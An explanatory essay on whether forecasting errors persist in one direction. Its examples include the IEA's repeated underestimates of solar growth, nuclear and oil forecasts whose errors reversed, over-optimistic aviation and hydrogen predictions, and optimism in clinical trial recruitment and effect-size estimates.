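For each of four editions, the table shows the solar capacity in the central scenario and the year the world reached it. Capacity is the most power that equipment can deliver at once, and one gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.

| Edition | Solar capacity projected (GW) | For the year | Reached in about |
|---|---|---|---|
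| 2010 | 180 | 2024 | 2015 |
| 2012 | 600 | 2035 | 2019 |
| 2015 | 1,070 | 2040 | 2022 |
| 2018 | 2,540 | 2040 | 2025 |

The dates in the last column can shift by about a year, because some agencies count the output of the panels and others count the smaller amount that reaches the grid. The IEA raised its long-range forecast more than fourfold between the 2012 and 2018 editions, yet the world still reached the forecast in each edition at least 15 years early.

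Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the pattern famous with a chart of the solar capacity added each year. Koomey, describing the chart in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, writes that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Installations grew again the next year, and the agency made another nearly flat projection from a higher starting point.

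A little algebra shows why moving the starting point didn't help. Suppose the world adds A gigawatts in the year of the forecast, and additions then grow by a fraction g every year. A flat forecast for h years later is still A, while the outcome is A · (1 + g)^h, so

forecast / outcome = 1 / (1 + g)^h.

Yearly solar additions grew about 30% a year, from about 100 GW in 2018 to 634 GW in 2025, the latest IEA count given by Øvrebø (2026) in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. At that pace, a forecast that additions will stay flat is 41% too low after two years, 73% after five and 93% after ten. These percentages don't depend on the starting level, so updating it corrects the past error, but the next flat forecast will be too low by the same percentages.

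Koomey, an American energy analyst, also thought the flat line contradicted what was known about costs. The price of solar panels had fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of the total ever produced. If the world had added 100 GW a year for two decades after 2018, total capacity would have risen from about 500 GW to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and the price would have dropped by 40 to 49%. Buyers would presumably respond to such a drop by buying more panels each year. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar and wind power a grid could take. He had found such limits before in a US government model, where they held back wind power even when he and his colleagues added a high carbon tax.

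### Total energy demand came out about right

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland compared every edition of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with what followed. They report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewable power, especially solar, were far too low. The same staff made both sets of projections with the same method for the same publication, so general pessimism at the IEA can't explain the solar errors.

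Total demand is easier to forecast. It changes by a few percent a year, and for most of that period solar power was such a small part of it that even a tenfold error made almost no difference. Errors in the parts of a total can also offset each other. In 2006, James Winebrake and Denys Sakva evaluated two decades of US government energy forecasts. The five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 had an average error of only 0.1% for total energy use, but they put industry's use 5.9% too high on average and transport's 4.5% too low. Checking only the total would have missed these biases in two of its largest parts. They also found no sign that the forecasts for each sector had improved over the two decades.

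### Forecasts or scenarios?

The IEA's reply, according to an opinion piece in pv magazine USA by Hoekstra, a critic, is that the outlook contains no forecasts. He says the agency maintains that it describes a scenario in which governments keep their current policies and add no new ones, and that it isn't responsible if people read this as a prediction. The current editions still use scenarios defined by policy. According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a report for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already legislated or in force, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted.

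The defence is reasonable in principle, since a statement about what would happen without new subsidies isn't wrong just because governments introduced them. In *Hits and Misses*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. accepts that scenarios are not predictions, but argues that they need some plausibility to be of practical use. One can also ask whether new policies account for the errors.

Hoekstra thinks unplanned subsidies don't explain the misses, because governments would have had to add large ones every year, which did not always happen. Koomey compared the agency's own scenarios. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies as they expired almost doubled the yearly solar additions in 2040, and a more ambitious set of climate policies doubled them again. He concluded that the model treated policy as the main driver of solar power, perhaps the only one. But if past policies had produced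 rapid growth, keeping them should have produced more of it. A fixed subsidy budget could explain flat yearly additions, but only if the price of panels stayed the same.

This defence is harder to apply to the agency's most ambitious scenario, which doesn't assume current policies. It starts from net-zero emissions in 2050 and works backwards to what would be needed. Lopez and his co-authors found that solar additions in the 2022 edition of that scenario peaked at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world added roughly that much in 2025. The IEA counts 634 GW for the year, while PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* reports a count of 664 GW from the industry association SolarPower Europe. The comparison doesn't prove an error, because the scenario could have reached its goal with other technologies, but it does suggest that something besides missing policies was keeping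 the solar figures down.

The agency's yearly *Renewables* report also includes a "main case" for about the next five years, which the agency calls a forecast. If the defence fully explained the bias, these forecasts should not have shown it.

### The record revision of 2022

In December 2022 the IEA announced its largest ever upward revision to its renewable power forecast. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three successive editions of the forecast, all covering 2022 to 2026.

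| Edition of *Renewables* | Renewable capacity added, 2022–2026 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 |
| 2021 | 1,496 |
| 2022 | 1,920 |
| Outcome, with the agency's estimate for 2026 | about 3,100 |

The outcome is the sum of the agency's own yearly figures, which are about 340 GW for 2022, just over 500 for 2023, around 700 for 2024, a record 800 for 2025, and an expected 733 for 2026. The 2025 figure is from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), and the agency's later figures imply about 820. The figures for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to more than the 2021 edition had forecast for all five years.

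Even after the record revision, the forecast was almost 40% too low. The agency had moved about a quarter of the distance from its previous figure to the outcome. Nordhaus, and later Coibion and Gorodnichenko, found similarly gradual revisions in economic forecasts. Some of the agency's remaining error came from later events that nobody could have known about in 2022.

The revision also gives the agency's defence some support. The IEA attributed the revision to high fossil fuel prices and new policies, many of them responses to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It raised its forecast by 30% for the European Union and, after a new five-year plan, by 35% for China. For most of the past two decades, governments that changed their renewable power policies made them more generous. A scenario that assumes policies won't change will be too pessimistic in such a period, and too optimistic when governments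 withdraw support.

### Has the bias ended?

By 2024 the once-flat forecasts had become much steeper. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, report that that year's outlook projected that solar generation would quadruple by 2030. In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast for renewable capacity added worldwide between 2025 and 2030 by 5%, or 248 GW. Solar made up more than 70% of the cut, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*. The agency took 140 GW off its solar forecast for the United States, where tax credits were ending early and the government had suspended permits on federal land. It also took 129 GW off its forecast for China.

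It is too early to say whether the agency is making its usual mistake, as many people who had followed its earlier record assumed. Most of the period is still to come, but there are now figures for the first year and a good estimate for the second.

| Quantity | Forecast of October 2025 (GW) | Latest figure (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| All renewables added in 2025 | 750 | about 820 |
| Solar added in 2025 | nearly 600 | 634 |
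| Solar added in 2026 | over 500 | 547 (expected) |
| Solar added in 2030 | approaching 700 | 632 (expected) |

The agency's forecast for 2025 was again too low, although the agency made it with only three months of the year left. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* gives a main case of 750 GW of new renewable capacity and an "accelerated" case of up to 840 GW, which came much closer. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports that the agency now expects 733 GW in 2026, a fall of 11%, which implies about 820 GW in 2025. The size of the solar error depends on when the additions were counted. The agency's April 2026 count of 605 GW, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), would have made the solar forecast almost exact, but by November the agency had raised the count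 to 634 GW.

The IEA's forecast for 2026 looks more accurate. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that in 2025 the agency expected solar additions to drop to a little over 500 GW in 2026. Additions are now falling, although extending the past trend would have made a drop seem unlikely. China stopped paying fixed prices for new solar power in June 2025 and made producers compete in auctions. According to the IEA's *Technology* (2026) chapter on solar and wind, developers rushed to finish projects before the change and then slowed down. Kizhakedath reports that China added almost 55% less solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier.

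The consultancy GlobalData also expects solar additions to fall in 2026, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). Øvrebø writes that the research firm BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the year from 649 GW in August to 556 GW by the end of November. If the year ends near these estimates, the IEA's forecast from a year earlier will have been slightly too low, and BloombergNEF's August forecast, made with only four months left in the year, will have been about 90 GW too high.

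Critics still say the IEA underestimates solar power. On November 4, 2026, *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) presented a new book on the agency's "consistent underestimation" of solar. That same week, the IEA published *Renewables 2026* and forecast the first fall in solar additions for more than a decade. In that report, it expects 3.6 terawatts (3,600 GW) of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), or about 600 GW a year, slightly less than the world added in 2025.

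The *World Energy Outlook* also projects that yearly solar additions will stay nearly flat from the latest figure. In the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, pv magazine reports, they stall at about the 2024 level, mainly because grids struggle to absorb more solar power. In the Stated Policies Scenario, they average about 650 GW. The main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, according to Evans. The agency's forecasts were also nearly flat when critics first complained, but this time they may be right, or even too high. A flat forecast is far too low when additions grow by 30% a year, but has no bias when growth stops. For 2026, repeating the 2025 figure would give a forecast about 90 GW too high.

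Lopez and his co-authors expect the solar market to reach 1,000 GW a year at some point between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. BloombergNEF now expects much less, 658 GW in 2030, which is close to the IEA's 632 GW. Past errors can't settle which forecast is closer, because they support two opposite guesses. The IEA has been too pessimistic about solar power for two decades, which suggests that its 2030 figure is too low. But it has also just lowered that figure, and forecasters who adjust gradually usually need to revise further in the same direction, so the figure may still be too high.

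### Nuclear power, oil and gas

Forecasts of nuclear power have missed in both directions, but those made in the 1970s were far too high. Early in that decade, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was about 350 GW. The forecasters had assumed that electricity use would keep doubling about every ten years and that reactors would become cheaper. Instead, demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, reactors became more expensive, and American utilities cancelled more than a hundred of them. For about a decade, the agencies repeatedly cut their forecasts, but each new figure was still too high. Solar forecasts, by contrast, have repeatedly been too low.

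After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, few people expected nuclear power to grow much, and some forecasts became too pessimistic. In the late 1990s the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, projected that around half of American nuclear capacity would close by 2020. It expected many owners to shut their reactors when the 40-year licences ran out, or sooner. Instead, from 2000 onwards, regulators extended most licences by 20 years, and engineers got more power out of existing plants. In 2020 the country had almost as much nuclear capacity as in 1998.

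By then expectations had risen and fallen again. In 2010, when many governments were planning new reactors, the International Atomic Energy Agency projected between 546 and 803 GW of nuclear capacity for 2030. The Fukushima accident followed in 2011. In 2025 the world had less than 400 GW, so reaching even the low figure would require building more capacity in five years than the industry ever has. Correcting for the errors of the 1970s would have made the American forecasts of the 1990s worse, and then correcting for the 1990s errors would have made the 2010 forecasts worse.

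The EIA has regularly published comparisons of its old projections with the outcomes, and its errors on oil prices changed direction in the same way. In the early 1980s it expected oil to keep getting more expensive, but the price collapsed in 1986. In its outlook for 2000 it projected a 2010 price of about $21 a barrel in 1998 dollars, and the actual price was nearly three times as high. By 2014 it expected oil to cost almost $100 in 2020. The price was about $64 in 2019 and $42 in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand.

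Natural gas went through a similar change because of a technology the EIA had underrated. In its 2005 outlook, the EIA expected the United States to import more than six trillion cubic feet of liquefied gas in 2025. Drillers then learned to extract gas cheaply from shale, and in 2025 the country was the world's largest exporter of liquefied gas. Some of the EIA's other errors stayed in the same direction, though. Alexander Gilbert and Benjamin Sovacool found in 2016 that its outlooks had repeatedly underestimated wind and solar power, much as the IEA's had.

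### Hydrogen projects that did not get built

Plans for green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, have so far been much too optimistic. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2025), Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research tracked 190 projects over three years. Only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 was finished on schedule.

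Developers kept announcing new projects anyway. Over the same three years, the capacity they planned to have ready by 2030 nearly tripled, to 422 GW. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimated that building all of it would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies unless governments put a price on carbon, far more than governments had promised. Developers' plans have since started to shrink. In 2025 the IEA calculated that planned projects could produce 37 million tonnes of low-emission hydrogen in 2030, down from 49 million the year before.

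Announcing a plant costs little and can help a developer attract investors or qualify for a subsidy, while developers who think hydrogen is a bad investment announce nothing. The next announcements will therefore probably be too optimistic as well. It is less clear by how much, because the 7% figure covers a single year in a very young industry and counts a plant that opened a year late as a failure.

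The developers' optimism can bias official forecasts, because agencies often build their outlooks partly from lists of planned projects. If they count every plan, they will forecast too much construction. Counting only plants already under construction will make their longer forecasts too low for a technology such as solar power, because developers can plan and finish a project within a year or two.

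### What experts expected solar and wind power to cost

Most of these forecasts are of quantities, but experts also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall, even though they can study costs in detail. For a 2022 article in the journal *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall in the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020, all from the large computer models that researchers use to study climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%, but the cost fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 under the average projection and about $54 under the most optimistic, but it actually cost about $20.

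Errors that large and uniform can't be bad luck across thousands of separate judgements. The models shared assumptions, including lower limits on the future cost of solar power, and modellers often took their cost figures from the same few sources. Extending the past trend would have produced much more accurate forecasts. J. Doyne Farmer, one of Way's co-authors, had already shown with Lafond that such extensions had no significant bias over a decade across 53 technologies. But people now study solar power because it succeeded, and a test on one successful technology can't show that experts are generally too pessimistic about costs.

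Jing Meng and colleagues made a broader comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They compared the 2019 costs of several energy technologies with forecasts that experts had given in structured interviews and with forecasts from simple models fitted to past costs and production. The models' central estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But nearly all the forecasts from both sources were too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues thought that policy and markets had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts nor the historical data reflected. If so, part of the error had a common cause, and the agreement between technologies is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it seems.

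Few researchers have repeated a survey of experts after an error became clear, but Ryan Wiser and colleagues did so for wind power. In 2015 they surveyed 163 specialists, who expected the cost of wind energy to fall by 24 to 30% by 2030 and by 35 to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. Costs fell much faster than that over the next five years. In 2020 the team surveyed 140 specialists, who expected costs to fall another 37 to 49% by 2050. Because they were starting from a much lower cost, their estimates of the 2050 cost were about half those in the first survey.

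In the second survey, the specialists mostly corrected their starting point, as the IEA did in its solar projections. The percentage by which they expected costs to fall had changed only a little, although the second survey covered five fewer years. If wind power had kept beating expectations, the second survey would probably also have been too pessimistic.

Interest rates and the prices of steel and shipping rose after 2021, and several offshore wind developers cancelled contracts because they could no longer build at the agreed price. In 2025 the IEA cut its growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter, and its *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* lists rising costs among the reasons. The dates the specialists forecast for are still years away, and costs may yet fall as they expected. But anyone who had lowered their offshore cost estimates further,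 to correct for the pessimism of 2015, would have been less accurate in the first few years.

### Why some errors lasted and others reversed

The IEA kept underestimating solar because it kept using much the same forecasting rule while falling prices and rising sales continued to reinforce each other. Cheaper panels increased sales, which paid for larger factories, which made panels cheaper still. Nothing in that process pulls growth back down towards a forecast that was too low.

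Errors in oil price forecasts, by contrast, tend to change direction. A high price funds new wells and leads people to use less oil, and both bring the price down after some years. A low price does the opposite. Forecasters who expect today's price to continue will therefore tend to be too high when oil is expensive and too low when it is cheap, even if they never change their method. Errors in nuclear forecasts also changed direction, but less regularly. The outcome depended on a few large decisions, such as whether regulators would extend a licence or a government would stop building after an accident, and those decisions didn't consistently favour more or less nuclear power.

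The length of a run of errors is a poor guide to whether the errors will continue. About twenty yearly editions of the solar projections were too low, but each looked ahead two decades or more, so the periods they covered overlap almost completely and the errors count as little more than one independent error. Koomey had better grounds than the length of the run for expecting the next solar projection to be too low, because he could identify the rule that produced the error and explain why costs would make it fail.

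The same kind of reasoning worked for the downturn. China's move to auctions was public knowledge, and anyone could work out that lower, less certain prices would put off developers. Kumar, writing for the trade site Saur Energy, reported that S&P Global, an American data company, had forecast a fall in solar installations in its outlook for 2026, even as the industry was finishing its best year ever.

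## Did aviation forecasts stay wrong in one direction?

Around 1900, well-known scientists doubted that people would ever fly, and by the 1960s aircraft makers expected to sell supersonic airliners by the hundred. These errors ran in opposite directions, but they don't establish a reversal in forecasting bias, because the scientists wrote mostly about what a machine could do and the aircraft makers about how many customers would pay for it. Testing for a reversal requires following each kind of forecast separately.

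### Doubts about powered flight

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made the most careful argument against flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article published in September 1901. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so small machines fly most easily. Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

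Newcomb returned to the subject after October 1903, when a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. People still quote the verdict from this second essay against him. He considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact that nobody could build a practicable machine for flying people long distances. He limited this claim to known materials, machinery and forms of force, and allowed that new discoveries might make flight possible in the twentieth century. He included the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903 without any such discovery, and covered 24 miles in a single flight in 1905. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's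 verdict to show how wrong he had been.

Newcomb's geometry was sound. In a 1908 article for The Century, an American magazine, the Wrights recalled that as boys they built ever larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger ones flew worse. Newcomb also conceded that his law compares only machines of the same design. But he wrongly doubted that better designs and lighter engines could compensate for the effect of size. The Wrights' first engine gave more power than they had expected, which let them add 150 pounds to a machine they had planned at 600 pounds.

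The most famous wrong forecast about flight hardly counts as a forecast, because its figure was a joke. Two days after Langley's failure and ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* put the wait at one to ten million years. It assumed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve flight from rudimentary wings, or ten thousand from none, and allowed engineers a thousand times as long. Its advice to spend the effort on something else seems to have been serious.

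Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction about human flight became more pessimistic as he and his brother Orville retold it. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's account of that year's disappointing glider trials, after which he predicted that men would fly, but not "within our lifetime". In a November 1908 speech in Paris, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, he said he had predicted fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so the first two versions are roughly the same forecast, but all three are recollections.

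Opinion had been more hopeful a few years earlier. The Wrights wrote in The Century that for a time between 1885 and 1900 there was "high hope that the age of flying was at hand". Then the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in their gliders. According to the Wrights, the public came to class believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. Wilbur said in a legal deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". Anyone who discounted the next claim because the hopes of the 1890s had failed would have agreed with Newcomb and soon been proved wrong.

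Even after 1903, people made errors in both directions at once. Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, recalled that three French enthusiasts had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the brothers' flights within three months. He still expected an independent solution to take at least five years. By the summer of 1909, French pilots were flying much farther than the Wrights had in 1905, so the French forecast was too optimistic by up to three years. Wilbur's forecast looks too pessimistic, but it is hard to score because the French had watched him fly by then.

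### Supersonic airliners and personal aircraft

Early experts also underestimated how many people would pay to fly. Newcomb thought even a successful machine would carry only its owner, and would hardly beat the train from Boston to New York on speed or price. *Aeroplane's Limitations as Seen by an Expert* (2020), a reprint of a newspaper article from the Wrights' time, reports that Orville thought the aeroplane would never do much passenger business. Airlines now carry about five billion passengers a year.

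After the Second World War, expectations of demand were often too high. American manufacturers built about 35,000 civil aircraft in 1946, most of them small, because they believed returning pilots and their families would want one. In 1948 they built about 7,000. Forecasts of demand for supersonic airliners were too high by a much larger margin.

| Forecast made in | Supersonic airliners expected | Period | Outcome |
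|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,250 | 1972–1978 | 14 Concordes ever entered service |
| 1971 | 1,500 | In service by 2000 | The same 14 Concordes |
| 1980 | About 400, if viable | 1990–2010 | None |

According to FlightGlobal, the 1967 figure comes from a conference of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Sir George Edwards, the chairman of Concorde's British maker, gave the 1971 figure. A letter to *Flight International*, available on FlightGlobal, quotes him but gives the usual prediction as 200 to 300.

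Concorde did what its engineers had promised and carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it used a lot of fuel, which became expensive after 1973, and it competed with new wide-body jets that made ordinary tickets cheaper. Its sonic boom also kept it off most routes over land. *Supersonic transport* notes that Congress stopped paying for a larger and faster American rival in 1971.

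The 1980 forecast reflected some of these lessons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, part of a study for the US Congress, counted only long routes over water and still estimated a market for 300 to 500 supersonic airliners. Elsewhere in the study, the Office expected about 400 sales if someone could develop an economically viable and environmentally acceptable aircraft. Nobody did, so the forecast was never strictly tested. According to a later National Academies review of another American plan, demand was hard to estimate because travellers had never had the option of an affordable supersonic flight and could not easily predict how often they would take one.

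Forecasts of what aircraft could do became too optimistic as well. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, Douglas publicised a design in 1961 for an airliner that could fly at three times the speed of sound by 1970. In 1986 President Reagan spoke of a plane that could fly from Washington to Tokyo within two hours by the end of the 1990s, but the government cancelled the project in 1993. The American startup Boom planned to have a supersonic airliner in service in 2023, but by the end of 2025 it had flown only a one-third-scale test aircraft.

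The errors in the best-known forecasts therefore did change direction, both for what aircraft could do and for how many people would pay. But people remember these forecasts because they were badly wrong, so the forecasts can't show what the average expert thought. Nobody surveyed engineers in 1901, and a historian who quoted Lilienthal and Langley instead of Newcomb would make the profession look hopeful. Selection matters less for Concorde, because the letter gives the usual prediction as well as the extreme one. Edwards's figure was five to seven and a half times the usual one, but even 200 aircraft would have been about 14 times the number that entered service.

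### Airport traffic forecasts

Regular traffic forecasts avoid this problem because their publishers can't choose which ones people remember. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a national forecast nearly every year, and for a long time each one projected the first year in which US airlines would carry a billion passengers.

| Forecast published in | Year expected to reach one billion |
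|---|---|
| 2001 | 2010 |
| 2007 | 2015 |
| 2008 | 2016 |
| 2009 | 2021 |
| 2010 | 2023 |
| 2011 | 2021 |
| 2012 | 2024 |
| 2013 | 2027 |

In 2024 the airlines carried slightly fewer than a billion passengers. Every forecast from 2001 to 2012 was therefore too early, the first by at least 15 years. Most of the long delays followed a shock. The attacks of September 2001 came a few months after the first forecast in the table, and the financial crisis moved the expected date from 2016 to 2021 in a single year.

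After the crisis the FAA's forecasts were too low, at least for a while. The agency forecast a billion passengers in 2027, and steady growth from 2013 to that level would have meant about 840 million in 2019. Airlines carried about 925 million that year, so the forecast was about 9% too low. The pandemic then cut traffic by 60% in 2020, and traffic didn't pass its 2019 level until 2023. Over eleven years, the same forecast's error might well have been close to zero.

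The FAA's forecasts from just before the pandemic left little room for such a shock. FAA (2020) expected domestic passenger numbers to grow by 2.0% a year for 20 years. The FAA's *2019 TAF*, a set of forecasts for individual airports, included optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for 61 large and medium-sized airports, but neither accounted for the coronavirus.

Forecasts for single airports have larger errors than national forecasts, because an airline can move its flights to another airport. In a 1990 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Juan Maldonado compared forecasts for 22 New England airports with actual results. The forecasts were off by more than 20% on average after five years and by about 40% after ten. These averages ignore the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether the forecasts were usually too high or too low.

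Some airports have outgrown their forecasts. San Diego International Airport's *Aviation Activity Forecast* (2019) was an update meant partly to explain why traffic had grown faster than forecast since 2011. The Port of Seattle's *Introduction to Aviation Forecasting* (2026) shows that in 2015 planners expected demand of 56.0 million passengers in 2027, and in 2019, after several years of fast growth, they raised this to 61.1 million. The airport handled about 52.6 million in 2024, so it would need to grow by about 5% a year to reach the newer figure and about 2% a year to reach the older one. The 2019 revision will probably turn out to have made the forecast worse.

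### Steady optimism or a few bad shocks?

Suh and Ryerson (2019), in *Forecast to grow*, trace errors in airport forecasts to two causes, planners' optimism and an uncertain economy. Either can produce forecasts that are too high on average. Suppose traffic grows by 3% a year, but each year also brings a one in ten chance of a shock that permanently lowers it by 15%. A planner who correctly forecasts growth in ordinary years and ignores shocks will be right about traffic ten years ahead only if no shock occurs, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Otherwise the forecast is too high. On average, traffic will end up at

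(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85)¹⁰ = 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

of the forecast, or 14% below it. Nothing comparable pushes traffic up. It can fall by more than half in a year, but airlines can't double their fleets that quickly.

San Diego's forecast and the FAA's national forecast both underestimated growth between 2011 and 2019. This counts against optimism as the explanation, because optimistic planners would also forecast too high in decades without a shock. The evidence isn't strong, since planners made both forecasts shortly after a recession, when they had already lowered their expectations, and San Diego is only one airport.

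There are also good reasons to expect some consistent optimism in forecasts for individual airports. In a review of airport forecasting methods, the National Academies discuss optimism bias and note that large construction projects usually require medium- and long-term forecasts. An airport that wants a new runway has an interest in a high traffic forecast, much as sponsors of other transport projects do in low cost estimates.

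The two causes call for different remedies. If planners are steadily optimistic, forecasters should lower an airport's forecast for every year. If the bias comes from shocks, they should state how likely a large drop is, but shouldn't expect traffic to fall short of the forecast in the next ordinary year. Suh and Ryerson do both. They adjust an airport's forecast using past forecast errors at similar airports, and they estimate the chance of a severe drop in passenger numbers. Suh's dissertation, *Forecast To Grow* (2018), estimates that chance for the following ten years.

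### Air taxis and cleaner fuel

The first deadlines for electric air taxis, small aircraft that take off vertically, have passed. In 2017 Uber planned to sell flights in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023. Joby, which took over Uber's air taxi business, aimed for 2024 and then 2025. The German company Volocopter hoped to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics, but it sold no flights there and filed for insolvency that December. By the end of 2025 the FAA had not certified any such aircraft to carry paying passengers. But in March 2025 Chinese regulators allowed two operators to start commercial flights with a pilotless two-seater made by EHang.

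These dates were too optimistic about certification and engineering, much like the early dates for driverless cars, and they came from companies that needed investors. They don't show whether forecasts of demand are too high. In 2018 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast a market of $1.5 trillion a year by 2040, and in 2021 it cut this to $1 trillion. Nobody can judge either forecast until passengers can buy tickets in large numbers.

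Producers make sustainable aviation fuel from waste oils, plants or captured carbon. The technology works, and in November 2023 Virgin Atlantic flew an airliner from London to New York on this fuel alone. The difficulty is the price, which is at least twice that of ordinary jet fuel, and the industry has missed its targets by huge margins. In 2007 IATA set a goal of 10% alternative fuel by 2017, but the actual share that year was well below 0.1%. The FAA wanted American airlines to use a billion gallons a year by 2018, but they used about two million.

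Targets are set partly to persuade others to invest, so missing a target is weaker evidence of bias than missing a forecast. IATA also publishes short-term forecasts, and the periods covered by the first of these have ended.

| Year | Forecast the previous December (million tonnes) | Outcome (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 1.9 (estimate of December 2025) |
| 2026 | 2.4 | Not yet known |

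Both expired forecasts were too optimistic, but the second was much closer. Even the 2026 figure would be only about 0.8% of airline fuel use. Airlines have little reason to pay double for fuel that doesn't make flights faster, so voluntary demand will probably stay small while the price gap lasts. But the European Union requires suppliers to blend it in, at 2% in 2025 and 6% in 2030, so a forecast for Europe now depends mostly on whether governments keep and enforce that law.

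## Do forecasts in medicine keep the same bias?

For as long as anyone has checked, medical researchers have been too optimistic about how many patients will join a clinical trial and how well a new treatment will work. Government statisticians' forecasts of how long people will live were too pessimistic for decades and then became too optimistic.

### Patients who never join

*IMproving PArticipation of patients in Clinical Trials* reports that the American pharmacologist Louis Lasagna observed in the 1970s that eligible patients become much scarcer once a trial starts recruiting. Researchers now call this Lasagna's law. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* also quotes a harsher rule, Muench's third law, by which the number of cases promised "must be divided by a factor of at least 10".

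The measured shortfall is smaller than that. *What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* (2006) reviewed 114 trials that the UK's main public funders supported between 1994 and 2002. Fewer than a third met their original recruitment target, and 45% failed to reach 80% of it. About half needed more time. The most common early problem was that doctors saw fewer eligible patients than expected, as Lasagna had described.

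Sully, Julious and Nicholl repeated the review in 2013 for trials that recruited between 2002 and 2008. Of these, 55% reached their original target, but 45% still needed an extension, and the success rate did not improve within the period. The bias seems to have shrunk between the two reviews, but the success rate is a poor measure of how much, because a trial that reaches its target two years late still counts as a success. Trials also stop recruiting once they have enough patients, so they can fall far short of their targets but rarely go far beyond them. In 2019 *Optimising recruitment into trials using an internal pilot* still described recruitment targets as often overly optimistic, citing earlier reviews.

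A recruitment target is partly a promise to a funder, so it may not show what the researchers privately believe. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman and his colleagues therefore collected forecasts from 740 lead investigators, who gave the probability that their own newly registered trial would succeed on its main measure, recruit enough patients and close on time. On average, the investigators overestimated each probability.

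Kimmelman's team scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The investigators averaged 0.25 for the main result, 0.38 for recruitment and 0.52 for the closing date. A forecaster who gave every trial a 72% chance of closing on time would score 0.52 if they all closed late. Only about one in six of the investigators the team contacted replied, and those who didn't reply may have been more realistic.

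### How well the new treatment will work

Designers also have to state how large a benefit they expect to detect, because it determines how many patients they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the average difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation among patients. A designer who assumes d = 0.60 needs about 44 patients per group, and one who assumes 0.43 needs about 87. If the true value is 0.43, the smaller trial has only about an even chance of detecting the benefit.

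*The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* found that, across 50 trials, the median benefit was 0.60 as assumed in the final plans and 0.43 in the results. The designers overestimated the benefit in 40 trials and underestimated it in 10, and the median overestimate was 59%. Review by ethics committees did little to correct this. Seven trials changed their calculation during review, but only two of them lowered the assumed benefit.

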